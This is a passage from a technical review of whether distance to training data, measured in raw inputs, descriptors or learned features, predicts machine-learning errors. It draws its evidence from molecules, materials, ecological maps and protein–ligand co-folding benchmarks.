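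Ordinary errors are less extreme. Misclassified images were farther from the training data on average in most of Bonnasse-Gahot's networks, so misplacement weakens learned distance as a predictor of error but usually doesn't reverse the relationship. Suppose half of a model's errors are on unfamiliar inputs, and these are farther from the training data than a random correct prediction 90% of the time. If the other half are misplaced and are farther away only 50% of the time, the AUROC for errors is the average of 0.9 and 0.5, or 0.7. If they are farther away only 30% of the time, it falls to 0.6.

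### Learned features and descriptors for molecules

Molecules allow a direct comparison of the two kinds of distance, because chemists already have descriptors for them. In *A quantitative uncertainty metric controls error in neural network-driven chemical discovery*, Janet, Duan and colleagues (2019) trained a network on 1,901 metal complexes, each described by 155 numbers, to predict the energy difference between two magnetic states of a complex. They tested it on 116 complexes from a database of crystal structures, chosen to differ from the training data. The mean error was 8.6 kcal/mol, compared with 1.5 kcal/mol on the training data.

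They then kept only the predictions for complexes closest to the training data. When they measured distance in the descriptors, they could keep 64 complexes with a mean error below 6 kcal/mol, but no cutoff brought the error below 5. When they measured it in the last hidden layer, they could keep 76 with a mean error below 6, or about 30 with a mean error of 3.

The difference was also clear when Janet and colleagues trained a network on 6,614 small organic molecules and tested it on 127,000. Large errors were as common at small descriptor distances as at large ones, while distance in the learned features increased with the error.

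They say learned distance works better because it ignores descriptors that barely affect the prediction, like the paint in the braking example. The learned features for the metal complexes had more effective dimensions than the descriptors, so having fewer dimensions cannot explain the advantage here. Compression into a few dimensions may still help in other networks.

Janet and colleagues converted distance into an expected error in units of energy. They assumed that errors follow a normal distribution whose variance has a fixed part and a part that grows with distance, and fitted both parts on about 20 of the test complexes. Of the actual errors, 77% were within one standard deviation and 8% were more than two away. If the assumed distribution were correct, those figures would be about 68% and 5%, so the estimates were reasonable overall.

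Distances in learned features still failed to flag some large errors. For one manganese complex, the network's prediction was off by 32 kcal/mol, but the estimated standard deviation was only 9.4, near the bottom of a range from 8 to 24. The complex was close to the training data in the learned features, as it would be if the network had mapped it to the wrong place.

The same study gives some evidence that distance is linked to missing training data. When Janet and colleagues added the ten most distant complexes to the training set and retrained the network, the mean error fell from 8.6 to 7.1 kcal/mol. Removing the ten from the test set without retraining lowered it to 7.7. More than half of the improvement therefore came from excluding ten hard cases, and the rest probably came from the new training data.

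Hirschfeld and colleagues found a much less consistent picture in *Uncertainty Quantification Using Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction*. They used two kinds of network, one that learns features from a molecule's atoms and bonds and one that starts from a fingerprint. For each test molecule, they averaged the distance to its eight nearest training molecules, both in the 300 learned features and in the fingerprints. The fingerprint distance between two molecules was

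distance = −log₂(fragments in both / fragments in either).

It is 0 for identical fingerprints, 1 if the molecules share half their fragments and 2 if they share a quarter.

Neither distance was among the best methods overall, and no method tested ranked errors reliably across the five datasets. For example, one network predicts the variance of its own error. The mean rank correlation between its predictions and the actual errors was about 0.65 for a calculated measure of how readily molecules dissolve in fat, but only about 0.1 for laboratory measurements of a similar property. The laboratory values cover a narrow range and contain substantial random measurement error, which no distance can predict.

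The choice of network had less effect than the choice of dataset. The fingerprint networks' errors were often twice as large as the other networks', but the rank correlations were similar. Rankings were usually slightly worse when the test molecules had rarer core structures than the training molecules. Hirschfeld and colleagues cite Janet and colleagues' use of two datasets as an example of how a small selection can make one method look superior. They also point out that Janet and colleagues compared a calibrated distance with an ensemble (a group of models whose disagreement serves as the uncertainty estimate) that was not calibrated in the same way.

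Any distance that treats structurally similar molecules as close also fails for some properties, because of activity cliffs, where a small change in structure causes a large change in a molecule's effect. Learned features could in principle separate two similar molecules with very different effects, but only if the training data contain enough examples of the cliff.

The representation that best identifies unfamiliar molecules may not be the best for predicting errors. *Evaluating uncertainty-based active learning for accelerating the generalization of molecular property prediction* compares density scores from fingerprints and from learned features for models of solubility. Both scores predicted errors poorly across three models, with correlations of 0.12 to 0.15 for fingerprints and 0.14 to 0.18 for learned features. The fingerprint score was much better at identifying out-of-distribution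 molecules, with a correlation of 0.965, compared with 0.500 for learned features.

### A theorem about models trained on a single domain

In the braking example, one coordinate never varied, but many real training sets have thousands of constant properties. For instance, a model that classifies tissue under a microscope may be trained only on stained slides from similar equipment. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, call such training data single-domain and argue that it causes a particularly severe form of feature collapse.

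A linear model shows how different inputs can have the same learned features. Each input is the sum of a part that indicates the class and a part unrelated to it. Training minimises the classification error plus a penalty on large weights. Using the unrelated part would add to the penalty without reducing the error, so the best solution ignores it. A new input that differs from a training input only in the unrelated part therefore has exactly the same learned features as that training input.

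Their theorem covers learned features more generally. It concerns the class subspace, the few directions in which the features of the training classes mainly differ, and it makes three assumptions:

- Familiar inputs have little variation outside the class subspace. The average squared length of that part of their features is at most τ².
- Foreign inputs also have little variation outside the class subspace.
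- Inside the class subspace, foreign inputs have nearly the same features as familiar ones, with a remaining difference of ε.

The theorem then limits the difference between the nearest-neighbour distances of the two groups:

difference ≤ ε + 4τ².

The difference here is the smallest average change to one group's distances that would make their distribution match the other group's. With ε = 0 and τ = 0.1, the limit is 0.04. A related argument applies to Mahalanobis distance, which enlarges differences in directions with little variance. In practice, software adds a small constant to the variances to keep the calculation stable, which limits the enlargement.

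The formula is correct for squared distances but can fail for ordinary ones. Suppose every familiar test input coincides with a training point in the learned features, while every foreign input lies 0.1 outside the class subspace, directly above a training point. All three assumptions hold with ε = 0 and τ = 0.1. The nearest-neighbour distances are 0 and 0.1, and their difference exceeds the formula's limit of 0.04. An intermediate step of the proof has a term proportional to τ, which would allow this difference, but the final formula has τ² instead.

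In the same example, a threshold of 0.05 separates the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, so a small difference in distance can still be easy to detect. Distance fails only if the difference is small compared with the variation among familiar inputs. The theorem is therefore better read as describing how the signal shrinks than as proving that no distance can detect it.

Yang and colleagues tested the idea on eight image collections, including tissue samples, satellite images, food, clothing and rocks. They trained a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 learned features, on about two thirds of the classes in each collection. To measure collapse, they used the effective rank, which equals m if the features vary equally in m directions and not at all in the others. The effective rank was close to the number of training classes in six of the eight collections. It was 5.2 for a set of colon tissue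 images with six training classes. The rock and waste collections, whose classes contain more varied images, had much higher ranks.

Unfamiliar images were still detectable to some extent. In 38 of 40 tests, their features had a larger component outside the main directions of the training data than the features of familiar images did. Yang and colleagues set a threshold that flags 95% of unfamiliar images and measured the share of familiar images it also flags. This false-alarm rate averaged 35% for nearest-neighbour distance and 26% for Mahalanobis distance. The lower rate for Mahalanobis distance fits the idea that the signal distinguishing unfamiliar images lies in directions with little variance.

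These are tests of out-of-distribution detection, not of errors on the classes that the model knows.

### Training that preserves distances

One remedy is to train the network so that inputs that are far apart remain apart in the learned features. If f(x) stands for the learned features of input x, the requirement is

a‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ b‖x − y‖

for every pair of inputs x and y, with constants a and b above zero. Mathematicians call this a bi-Lipschitz condition. The lower limit prevents collapse, and the upper limit keeps small changes to an input from causing large changes in its features.

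*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) proposes this condition to make distance and density in learned features more reliable. There are two common ways to encourage it. A gradient penalty raises the training loss when the features respond too weakly or too strongly to changes in the input. Spectral normalisation, which takes less computation, limits how much each layer's weights can stretch any vector.

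Spectral normalisation relies on residual blocks, which add a correction to their input instead of replacing it:

f(x) = x + g(x).

Suppose that between any two inputs, the correction g changes by at most c times the distance between them, with c below 1. Then g can shrink or stretch that distance by at most a fraction c, so the distance after the block is between 1 − c and 1 + c times the distance before it. In the braking example with c = 0.5, the car at (5, 4) would be at least 2 from every training point, and the car at (6, 0) would be at most 1.5 from the nearest one. Learned distance would then correctly rank the icy road as riskier, but it would also rank unusual paint as riskier, because the limit on g preserves both differences.

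The guarantee is weak in a deep network. After ten blocks with c = 0.5, a distance could be anywhere from a thousandth of its original size to 58 times that size. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) notes that most researchers get better results with limits above 1, where the guarantee no longer applies. It also proves that, under fairly mild conditions, convolutional residual blocks preserve distances between blurred versions of images. Two images that differ only in fine detail may therefore end up with nearly the same features.

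*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) tested these remedies on several image datasets. The bi-Lipschitz methods reduced collapse, mostly because of the residual connections rather than the limit on the weights. Training a network to reconstruct its input as well as classify it did not prevent collapse.

Preserving more information can also do harm. In the same paper, networks trained on ordinary MNIST digits performed worse on coloured digits when the design forced the learned features to include colour. Colour is irrelevant to which digit an image shows, so this resembles the paint case.

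*Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) objects that strict limits can themselves cause collapse. It cites a theorem that if a function changes slowly, its values for random inputs stay close to their average. The theorem shows that the features bunch together, but not that they lose information about distance. Multiplying every feature by 0.1 also bunches them together but leaves the order of all distances unchanged. Collapse is a problem when some differences shrink much more than others.

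A more basic limitation is that the method needs a suitable distance between inputs. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) points out that spectral normalisation preserves Euclidean distance in the input, and that choosing a good distance is hard for high-dimensional data. For photographs, the method partly brings back pixel distance, under which an image with a whisker shifted is farther from the original than one with the whisker missing.

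The best recent evidence for distance-preserving training comes from numerical tables. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, took real inputs from 13 datasets with 4 to 21 features and generated artificial outcomes for them. Because they had generated the outcomes themselves, they could calculate a model's expected error at each input, averaged over all the functions that could plausibly have produced the training data. They then measured how well 17 methods ranked inputs by the part of this error not caused by random noise.

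One of the top three methods was a form of SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process), which combines spectral normalisation with an output layer whose uncertainty grows as an input's features move away from those of the training data. Deep kernel learning, a similar method without the distance constraint, did not reach the top three. The two also differ in how they model noise and fit the network, so this comparison alone cannot show how much the constraint helped.

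The other two methods in the top three were Gaussian processes that used the raw inputs. A Gaussian process predicts from the training examples, giving more weight to closer ones, and becomes less certain farther from them. These two learned a separate distance scale for each input feature, so they could reduce the influence of irrelevant features without removing them. The same three methods ranked highest whether Wizgall and colleagues generated the true function from a Gaussian process, a set of decision trees or a neural network.

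### Earlier layers and features from other models

Another remedy is to measure distance in earlier layers, which usually keep more detail about the input. The last layer has to support only the final decision. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that Mahalanobis distance on multi-scale features, which combine several levels of a network, is better at detecting out-of-distribution images, and that training each class to form a tighter cluster makes detection worse. Neither result is about errors on familiar classes. For those errors, the class distances that Ji and colleagues combined from several layers did much worse than the network's own class probabilities.

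Features can also come from a different model. Yang and colleagues used DINOv2, an image network trained without labels on a large and varied collection of photographs. The table gives the average false-alarm rates of Mahalanobis distance in five sets of features, where lower is better. Foreign images come from a different domain than the training data, as when a tissue classifier is given a satellite photograph, while new classes come from the same domain.

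| Features | Foreign images | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, unchanged | 1% | 81% |
| DINOv2, trained further on the task | 22% | 68% |
| ResNet-50, trained on the task | 26% | 70% |
| ResNet-50, trained to group each class tightly | 32% | 81% |
| ResNet-50, guided by DINOv2 | 14% | 59% |

The first two rows show most clearly that features which keep everything are not best at every task. DINOv2 detected foreign images almost perfectly until Yang and colleagues trained it further on a single domain, which raised its false-alarm rate from 1% to 22%. The same training helped it detect new classes, because it had to learn the differences between similar kinds of tissue or rock.

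The last row shows the remedy that Yang and colleagues propose. They train the ResNet-50 to classify images and, at the same time, to predict DINOv2's features with the class-separating directions removed. The second task rewards the network for keeping differences that classification alone would discard. DINOv2 is needed only during training. The method improved detection of both kinds of unfamiliar image, but its false-alarm rate of 59% for new classes is still too high for most uses.

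Distances in one model's features can help estimate another model's errors, even when the first model is less accurate. *Improved Uncertainty Estimation of Graph Neural Network Potentials* (2024) estimates errors in the predicted energies of materials. For predictions by a network called EquiformerV2, distances in the features of the less accurate GemNet-OC gave better-calibrated error estimates than distances in EquiformerV2's own features. One possible reason is that the two networks do not collapse or misplace the same inputs, but the result does not establish this.

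The same paper found that it was crucial to use features that do not change when a material is rotated. Rotation does not change a material's energy, but it can change some of a network's internal features. Measured in those features, a rotated copy of a training example would be far from the original. So besides discarding relevant differences between inputs, learned features can also keep irrelevant ones.

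### When to expect each space to do better

Distances in raw inputs or simple descriptors are likely to work better when there are few features, most of them affect the answer, and new inputs may vary in ways that the training data did not. The icy road is an example of such new variation, and the numerical tables of Wizgall and colleagues have few features. It helps to adjust the scale of each feature to the task, as their Gaussian processes did.

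Distances in learned features are likely to predict test error better than distances in raw inputs when the raw inputs contain many irrelevant differences and the training data include those differences. For example, a network trained on cats in many positions can learn that position does not affect the label. The network also needs to be reasonably accurate, since features that mix up the classes will place many inputs near training examples from the wrong class. If most unfamiliar inputs come from a different domain, features from a broadly trained model are better than features from a network trained only on the task.

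These conditions are hard to check in advance. Test accuracy does not reveal collapse, and Hirschfeld and colleagues could not find a dataset property that predicts when every method will rank errors poorly. Developers can instead compare the spaces on a small set of labelled examples that resemble the unfamiliar inputs they expect. Combining several scores by trusting the most pessimistic does not always help. When Janet and colleagues tried this with descriptor distance, learned distance and their other uncertainty scores, it did no better than learned distance alone.

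## Evidence from molecules, materials and environmental maps

Chemists, materials scientists and ecologists call the region where they trust a model its applicability domain. In *Outlier-Based Domain of Applicability Identification for Materials Property Prediction Models*, Panapitiya and Saldanha (2023) list the usual methods, which define the domain by the range of each descriptor, the distance to the training data or the density of the data. None of these methods uses the model's errors, so researchers have to check separately that predictions are better inside the domain than outside it.

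Sheridan, Feuston and colleagues (2004), in *Similarity to Molecules in the Training Set Is a Good Discriminator*, tested whether similarity to the training data identifies the better predictions from models that predict a molecule's biological activity from its structure. They used 20 sets of molecules with measured activities, repeatedly holding some molecules back and predicting their activities from the rest. Predictions were better for molecules that were more similar to their closest training molecule, and for those with more training molecules above a chosen similarity. This held for every type of model and descriptor they tried, and the similarity could be calculated with a different descriptor from the one the model used.

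The pattern was weaker for many of the more diverse training sets. It appeared stronger where similar molecules tended to have similar activities, which fits the slope argument in the section on nearest neighbours.

### Activity cliffs and other nearby errors

Fan, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the accuracy and generalizability of molecular property regression models*, built a test set from activity cliffs, which are pairs of nearly identical molecules with very different properties. The property was lipophilicity, which measures how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water, on a scale where one unit is a factor of ten. The molecules in each pair had a fingerprint similarity above 0.75 but differed in lipophilicity by more than one unit. The researchers put one molecule of each pair in the training set and the other in a test set of 290 molecules.

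A graph network called GEM had a root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) of 0.674 on these molecules and 0.660 on a different test set, whose molecules had core structures missing from the training data. Molecules with a near-identical molecule in the training data were therefore about as hard to predict as molecules with an unfamiliar core. This is close to a worst case, because Fan and colleagues chose pairs with large differences in value. Copying the value of the near-identical molecule would have given an error above 1 every time, so the network had learned part of the difference.

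Panapitiya and Saldanha measured how common errors are on molecules close to the training data, using 20,229 molecules with known solubility. They trained a model 1,000 times on random subsets, holding out each molecule about 100 times. They labelled a fifth of the molecules as hard because the model's errors on them were large, variable or both. Separately, they ran 18 anomaly detection methods on the molecules' descriptors and counted a molecule as unusual if at least two methods flagged it.

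| Structure | Hard to predict | Not hard | Share that is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 2,693 | 5,765 | 32% |
| Ordinary | 1,353 | 10,418 | 11% |

Unusual molecules were hard nearly three times as often as ordinary ones, but most unusual molecules were easy, and a third of the hard ones had ordinary structures. As a yes-or-no score for finding hard molecules, unusualness has an AUROC of about 0.65. The test for unusualness was lenient, flagging 42% of the collection. A graded score might do better.

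The molecules that were hard to predict despite their ordinary structures often had very similar counterparts with quite different solubilities. Some of these pairs may be true activity cliffs. Others may be isomers (molecules with the same atoms in a different arrangement) that the descriptors barely distinguish, or pairs that differ only because of faulty measurements.

Using known errors to set the domain's boundaries can improve it. In *Identifying domains of applicability of machine learning models for materials science*, Sutton, Boley and colleagues (2020) search for regions where a model is accurate. Panapitiya and Saldanha define similar regions with simple limits on descriptors, such as at most six rings. Rejecting the 11% of test molecules outside their first 21 limits lowered the root-mean-square error from 1.04 to 0.90, while rejecting random molecules did not help.

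### Leaving out whole groups of materials

Materials scientists often test extrapolation by training a model without any materials of one kind, then testing it on that kind. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, ran over 700 such tests on three databases of computed properties, each with between 76,000 and a million materials. Each test left out one element, one row or column of the periodic table, or one class of crystal symmetry. The main task was to predict formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements.

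They compared five types of model. A random forest and a set of boosted trees used 273 descriptors of composition and structure. A neural network used a description of the electrons around each atom, a graph network called ALIGNN used the atoms and the bonds between them, and a language model called LLM-Prop read a text description of the crystal. The main measure of accuracy was

R² = 1 − mean squared error / variance of the true values.

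It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that does only as well as always guessing the average of the test set, and negative for a model that does worse.

Most of the tests were easy. On the Materials Project database, ALIGNN had an R² above 0.95 for 85% of the left-out elements, compared with 68% for the boosted trees. The symmetry tests were even easier, and ALIGNN's R² was above 0.95 in every test that left out a space group (the finest of the symmetry classes). A slight distortion can move a crystal into a different symmetry class, so the training set still contained materials very similar to the ones left out.

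How a model describes elements probably matters too. Most of the models describe an atom by properties such as electronegativity and place in the periodic table, which puts an unseen element close to familiar ones. LLM-Prop reads element symbols as separate pieces of text. If each symbol is its own category, magnesium is no closer to calcium than to chlorine. LLM-Prop was accurate on random test sets but was the worst model in most of the tests with a left-out element, and Li and colleagues suggest that its handling of element symbols is a possible cause.

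The main failures were hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. To find out why, Li and colleagues compressed each model's features to two dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. They then used kernel density estimation on this map to estimate the density of training data around each test material, and counted the material as covered if the density was above 0.001.

| Materials left out | Database | Features | Share covered |
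|---|---|---|---|
| Containing magnesium | JARVIS | Learned | 76% |
| Containing oxygen | JARVIS | Learned | 13% |
| Containing hydrogen | OQMD | Learned | 13% |
| With five or more elements | Materials Project | Learned | 92% |
| Containing an element from the fifth row | Materials Project | Descriptors | 93% |

Predictions for the 13% of oxygen compounds inside the covered region had an R² above 0.9, while those for the 87% outside it had an R² close to 0. Predictions for the few covered hydrogen compounds were also good, with an R² of 0.8. In the magnesium test, predictions for the 24% of materials outside the covered region had a much lower R² than the rest. Density therefore separated good predictions from bad ones within a single left-out group, which the label "out-of-distribution" cannot do because it applies to the whole group.

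*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, which describes how the GNoME models found 2.2 million stable crystals, calls accuracy on materials with more than four elements an emergent out-of-distribution ability. Li and colleagues found that 92% of such materials were in well-covered regions, and that ALIGNN's error on them was lower than on an ordinary test set. The error also fell gradually with more training data, without the sudden improvement that "emergent" usually implies.

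Density was much less informative about the errors of single materials. In the test with the fifth row left out, mean error tended to fall as density rose, and large errors were more common at low density, but density did not determine the error of any one material. Li and colleagues call for measures that track errors more closely. These results support the claim about averages from the start of this reference, but only weakly support the claim about ranking.

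### What the map and the threshold may distort

The densities come from a two-dimensional map and may differ from those in the full set of features. UMAP builds the map from each point's closest neighbours (50 in this study) and evens out the spacing between crowded and sparse areas. It also gives every material a position on the map, so a material far from all the training data in the full set of features could land beside a cluster.

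Whether a material meets the density threshold of 0.001 depends on the scale of the map. If UMAP drew the same map twice as wide and twice as high, every density would fall to a quarter. A material with a density of 0.002 would drop to 0.0005 and no longer count as covered. Each test has its own map, so 76% coverage in one test and 13% in another are not measured on a common scale. A moderate change of scale probably would not remove the large contrast between magnesium and oxygen, but a difference of a few percentage points would mean little.

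R² can also exaggerate or hide a difference in error because it depends on the spread of the true values. With a typical error of 0.2, R² is 0.96 if the true values have a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.36 if they have a standard deviation of 0.25. Predictions with a low R² can still be useful. On the Materials Project, ALIGNN consistently overestimated the formation energies of oxygen compounds, but its predictions had a correlation of 0.9 with the true values, so a simple correction could remove much of the error.

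Li and colleagues draw the same conclusions in the journal version, published in 2025. Its abstract is slightly more cautious than the preprint's, reporting good performance in "many" tasks instead of "most".

### When more training data makes errors worse

Li and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. More data always reduced the error on materials like those in the training set. But the error on fluorine compounds grew as they enlarged a training set without fluorine from 100 to 100,000 materials. In the largest database, the error on hydrogen compounds became five times as large when the training set grew from 10,000 to a million materials. Longer training had a similar effect on the boosted trees trained without fluorine, whose error on fluorine compounds fell for the first 20 rounds and then rose.

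The hydrogen errors were centred near zero when the model was trained on 1% of the available data, but they shifted upwards with more data, so the model increasingly overestimated the energies. Li and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the kinds of material in the training set, but they leave the root cause open.

This is consistent with the earlier argument that more data reduces error by bringing neighbours closer, because that argument assumes the new training examples come from the same source as the test inputs. Adding a million materials without hydrogen may not bring the training set any closer to a hydrogen compound in the respects that matter. Janet and colleagues, by contrast, added the most distant metal complexes to the training set, and their model improved.

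More data from regions that are already well covered may add little. *Exploiting redundancy in large materials datasets for efficient machine learning* trained models on older versions of three materials databases and tested them on materials from newer versions. Training on a selected 5% to 30% of the older data gave errors only about 10% higher than training on all of it.

### Unusual inputs and unusual values

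A molecule can be new to a model because of its structure or because its property value lies outside the training range. Chemists often look for the second kind, such as a material harder than any known one. But they can't measure a distance to the training values in advance, because the new molecule's value is what they are trying to predict.

Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues (2025) built *BOOM*, a benchmark that tests models on molecules with unusual property values. For each of ten molecular properties, they estimated how common each value was and put the molecules with the rarest values in a separate test set. Across more than 150 combinations of model and property, no model did well on every property. The best model's average error was about three times as large on the rare values as on ordinary test molecules.

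The models' predictions typically levelled off near the edge of the training range. The models often correctly placed a molecule near the top, but did not predict how far its value was above the training data. Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues (2025) found the same in *Known Unknowns* when they tested models on the highest 5% of values. A random forest cannot predict beyond the training range because it averages training values. The prediction alone therefore gives little indication that the true value is outside the range.

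One experiment in BOOM tests whether having already seen a molecule helps a network predict its property values when they are rare. Antoniuk and colleagues first trained a network on one property of every molecule in a dataset, including the test molecules. They then trained it on a second property, leaving out the molecules with rare values. Every test molecule was therefore at distance zero from the nearest molecule the network had seen. Compared with no pretraining, the first step increased errors on rare values when the correlation between the two properties was below 0.35, and reduced them when the properties were strongly correlated.

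Pretraining on large collections of molecules without property values reduced the error of three chemical language models by 12% to 35% on ordinary test molecules, but hardly changed their average error on molecules with rare property values.

Fan and colleagues trained GEM to predict molecular weight on molecules of up to 600 daltons and tested it on molecules between 600 and 700. Molecular weight is a weighted sum of atom counts, and every test molecule is heavier than every training molecule, so in a space of atom counts all the test molecules lie outside the convex hull of the training data. GEM's error was 29.5 daltons and its R² was −0.05, slightly worse than guessing the average test weight every time. Fan and colleagues then added rules to the training about how the weight changes when one atom replaces another, and the error fell to 0.007 daltons. The test molecules were still just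 as far from the training data, so distance alone could not have caused the original error.

Segal and colleagues reduce such errors with a model that predicts a new material's value from a training example and the difference between the two. It picks the training example for which this difference is most like a difference between two training examples. If the training inputs are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, a test input of 7 is 2 away from its nearest neighbour, 5, but the training data already contain differences of 2, such as that between 3 and 1. For the energy released when molecules dissolve in water, the method had an average error of 0.08 on the highest values, compared with 0.42 for the best of the other models. The improvement was much smaller for most other properties.

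### The area of applicability

Ecologists face a similar problem when they map soil or species from a limited number of field samples. A model can predict a value for every point on the map, including mountains when all the samples came from lowlands. In *Predicting into unknown space*, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) propose marking the part of the map where the model's measured error should still apply, which they call the area of applicability.

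The method first divides each predictor, such as temperature or rainfall, by its standard deviation in the training data. It then multiplies the predictor by its importance to the model, which is how much the error rises when someone shuffles that predictor's values. The dissimilarity index of a new location is

DI = distance to the nearest training point / average distance between training points.

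If the nearest training point is 2.46 away and the training points are 2.29 apart on average, the index is 1.07.

The weights make differences in important predictors count for more. Learned features have a similar effect in neural networks, but Meyer and Pebesma wanted a method that also works for random forests. Like learned features, the index can miss a change in a predictor that hardly varied in the training data, such as the ice in the braking example.

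The cutoff comes from cross-validation, in which the developer splits the training data into parts and predicts each part from the others. Meyer and Pebesma compute the index of every training point using only points from the other parts, then set the cutoff at the value that 95% of the training points fall below. The area therefore depends on how the developer split the data to estimate the error. If samples come in clusters and the split is random, most points have a close neighbour in another part, which gives a strict cutoff and a small area. Keeping each cluster within one part gives a looser cutoff and a larger area, but also a higher error estimate.

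They tested the method on 972 simulated mapping tasks in Europe, each with 25 to 100 samples and a random forest. Because they had generated the true map, they could compute the error everywhere. Inside the area, the error differed from the cross-validation estimate by an average of 0.002, for an outcome that ranged from 0 to 1 in their worked case. Outside the area, the error was considerably higher. They had chosen the 95% cutoff on these same simulations, which partly explains the close match. The simulated outcomes were also smooth functions of climate without measurement noise, which favours a method based on distance.

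The index still relies on a single nearest neighbour, which may be a stray point. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024), which describes software for the method, adds a count of the training points within the cutoff distance. This count is similar to the one Sheridan and colleagues used for molecules 20 years earlier.

### A map of underground fungi

Results from real field data are less clear. *Below-ground Fungal Biodiversity Can be Monitored Using Self-Supervised Learning Satellite Features* (Young, Van Nuland and colleagues, 2026) predicts the number of root-dwelling fungal species in the soil at about 12,000 sampled sites in Europe and Asia. A network trained without labels extracted features from a year of satellite images of each site, and boosted trees predicted the number of species from those features.

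The worst-predicted tenth of the samples accounted for 39.7% of the total error. On average, these samples were 0.83 standard deviations farther from the training data in the learned features than the rest. If the distances in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a random sample from the worst tenth is farther away than a random other sample about 72% of the time. The worst tenth also had a mean of 8 other samples within a kilometre, compared with 87 for the rest.

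Young and colleagues then asked how much of the error a user could find without knowing the correct answers. The table shows how much of the total error is in the tenth of samples that each method flags. The last column shows how much the mean error falls if the user rejects those samples.

| Samples flagged | Share of total error | Fall in mean error |
|---|---|---|
| A random tenth | 10% | 0% |
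| Farthest from the nearest training sample | 16.0% | 7% |
| Most novel in the learned features | 16.5% | 7% |
| Fewest samples within a kilometre | 16.7% | 7% |
| Highest predicted number of species | 19.4% | 10% |
| Largest actual errors | 39.7% | 33% |

Distance captures only about a fifth of the possible improvement. The predicted number of species does better, because errors are larger where there are more species. The mean error was 72 species in the quarter of samples with the highest predictions and 7 in the quarter with the lowest. The number of species doesn't fully account for the effect of distance, since the samples with the largest errors were also farther from the training data when Young and colleagues measured error relative to the observed number of species.

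The study also comes closer than most to testing whether distance causes error. With a random split, the typical test sample had a training sample at the same location, and the mean error was 29.9 species. When Young and colleagues kept samples within 25 metres of each other in the same part of the data, the typical distance to the nearest training sample rose to about two kilometres and the mean error rose to 40.0. Both splits used the same soil samples, so the increase cannot come from the distant samples being harder to predict. But samples from one site often share a research team and laboratory methods, so some of the benefit of close neighbours may come from the shared team and methods rather than from a similar environment.

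Models trained on one continent failed on the other. The R² was −9.8 for models trained in Europe and tested in Asia, and −0.05 in the opposite direction. Models based on climate, soil or land cover also failed. Young and colleagues attribute this to regional differences in tree hosts and in the pool of fungal species. Two forests can therefore look alike from space but have very different numbers of fungi, and the distance between their satellite features would not reflect this.

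## Evidence from protein and drug-binding prediction

Many drugs are small molecules that work by attaching to a protein. Chemists call such a molecule a ligand, and they want to predict how it sits in the protein (its pose) and how tightly it binds (its affinity). Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 predict the three-dimensional structure of the protein and ligand together from the protein's amino acid sequence and a chemical description of the ligand. Some also predict affinity. Co-folding models learn from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimental structures.

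A new complex (a protein bound to its ligand) can differ from the training data in its protein, its ligand or the way the two fit together, so its distance from that data depends on which of these the measure compares.

### Measures of similarity

Sequence identity is the share of amino acids that match when two protein sequences are lined up. Developers commonly treat a protein as new if its sequence identity with every training protein is below 40%. For ligands, the usual measure is fingerprint overlap, which is one minus the Jaccard distance between two molecular fingerprints. AlphaFold 3's developers used an overlap cutoff of 85%.

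Both cutoffs miss close matches, according to Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*. Proteins from one family can have the same shape and bind ligands in the same way even if fewer than 40% of their amino acids match. Ligands with different fingerprints can also fill the same pocket in nearly the same pose. The paper therefore uses a combined measure:

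similarity = pose overlap × pocket coverage.

The similarity between a test complex and a training complex is their pose overlap multiplied by their pocket coverage, on a scale from 0 to 100. Pose overlap compares the shapes of the two bound ligands and the positions of their chemical features. Pocket coverage is the share of the amino acids around the test ligand that line up with amino acids around the training ligand. A pose overlap of 90% and a pocket coverage of 30%, for example, give a similarity of 27. Each test complex's score is its similarity to the most similar training complex, so a low score means a large nearest-neighbour distance.

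Computing the pose overlap requires the test ligand's true pose, which the models are meant to predict. The measure is useful for studying failures, but a chemist can't compute it for a molecule whose pose nobody has measured. It also comes close to measuring whether a model could succeed by copying a training pose, since the copy is right when the true pose resembles it.

### The Runs N' Poses benchmark

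Škrinjar and colleagues built Runs N' Poses from 2,600 complexes released after 30 September 2021, the training cutoff of the four models they compared: AlphaFold 3, Protenix, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. Each model generated 25 candidate structures per complex and ranked them by its own confidence score. A prediction counted as a success if the distances between ligand and protein atoms were accurate and the typical error in the ligand's atom positions was below 2 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the size of an atom).

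All four models succeeded less often as similarity to the training data decreased. IPT Online's *Co-Folding Models*, a trade article, describes the decline as nearly linear, with success falling to about 20% for the most novel poses. The pattern remained when Škrinjar and colleagues kept only one complex from each group of similar ones, so a few heavily studied proteins cannot explain it.

Newer models also do badly on the most novel complexes. *Co-Folding with a Soup of Representations* (Jang, Kim and Ahn, 2026) tested four models on 90 ligands with a similarity below 20. The table compares the results with the same models' success on FoldBench, a general benchmark.

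| Model | Similarity below 20 (90 ligands) | FoldBench (526 ligand poses) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 28.9% | 61.2% |
| ESMFold2 | 27.8% | 64.3% |
| Protenix | 21.1% | 62.7% |
| OpenDDE | 15.6% | 55.3% |

With only 90 ligands, each figure in the first column has a margin of error of about 7 to 9 percentage points, and AlphaFold 3 is ahead of ESMFold2 by one ligand. Combining the internal features of all four models did not raise success above 28.9%. Other models may do better on such cases. According to the website BioAtlas, the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs reports an improvement over AlphaFold 3 on difficult Runs N' Poses cases.

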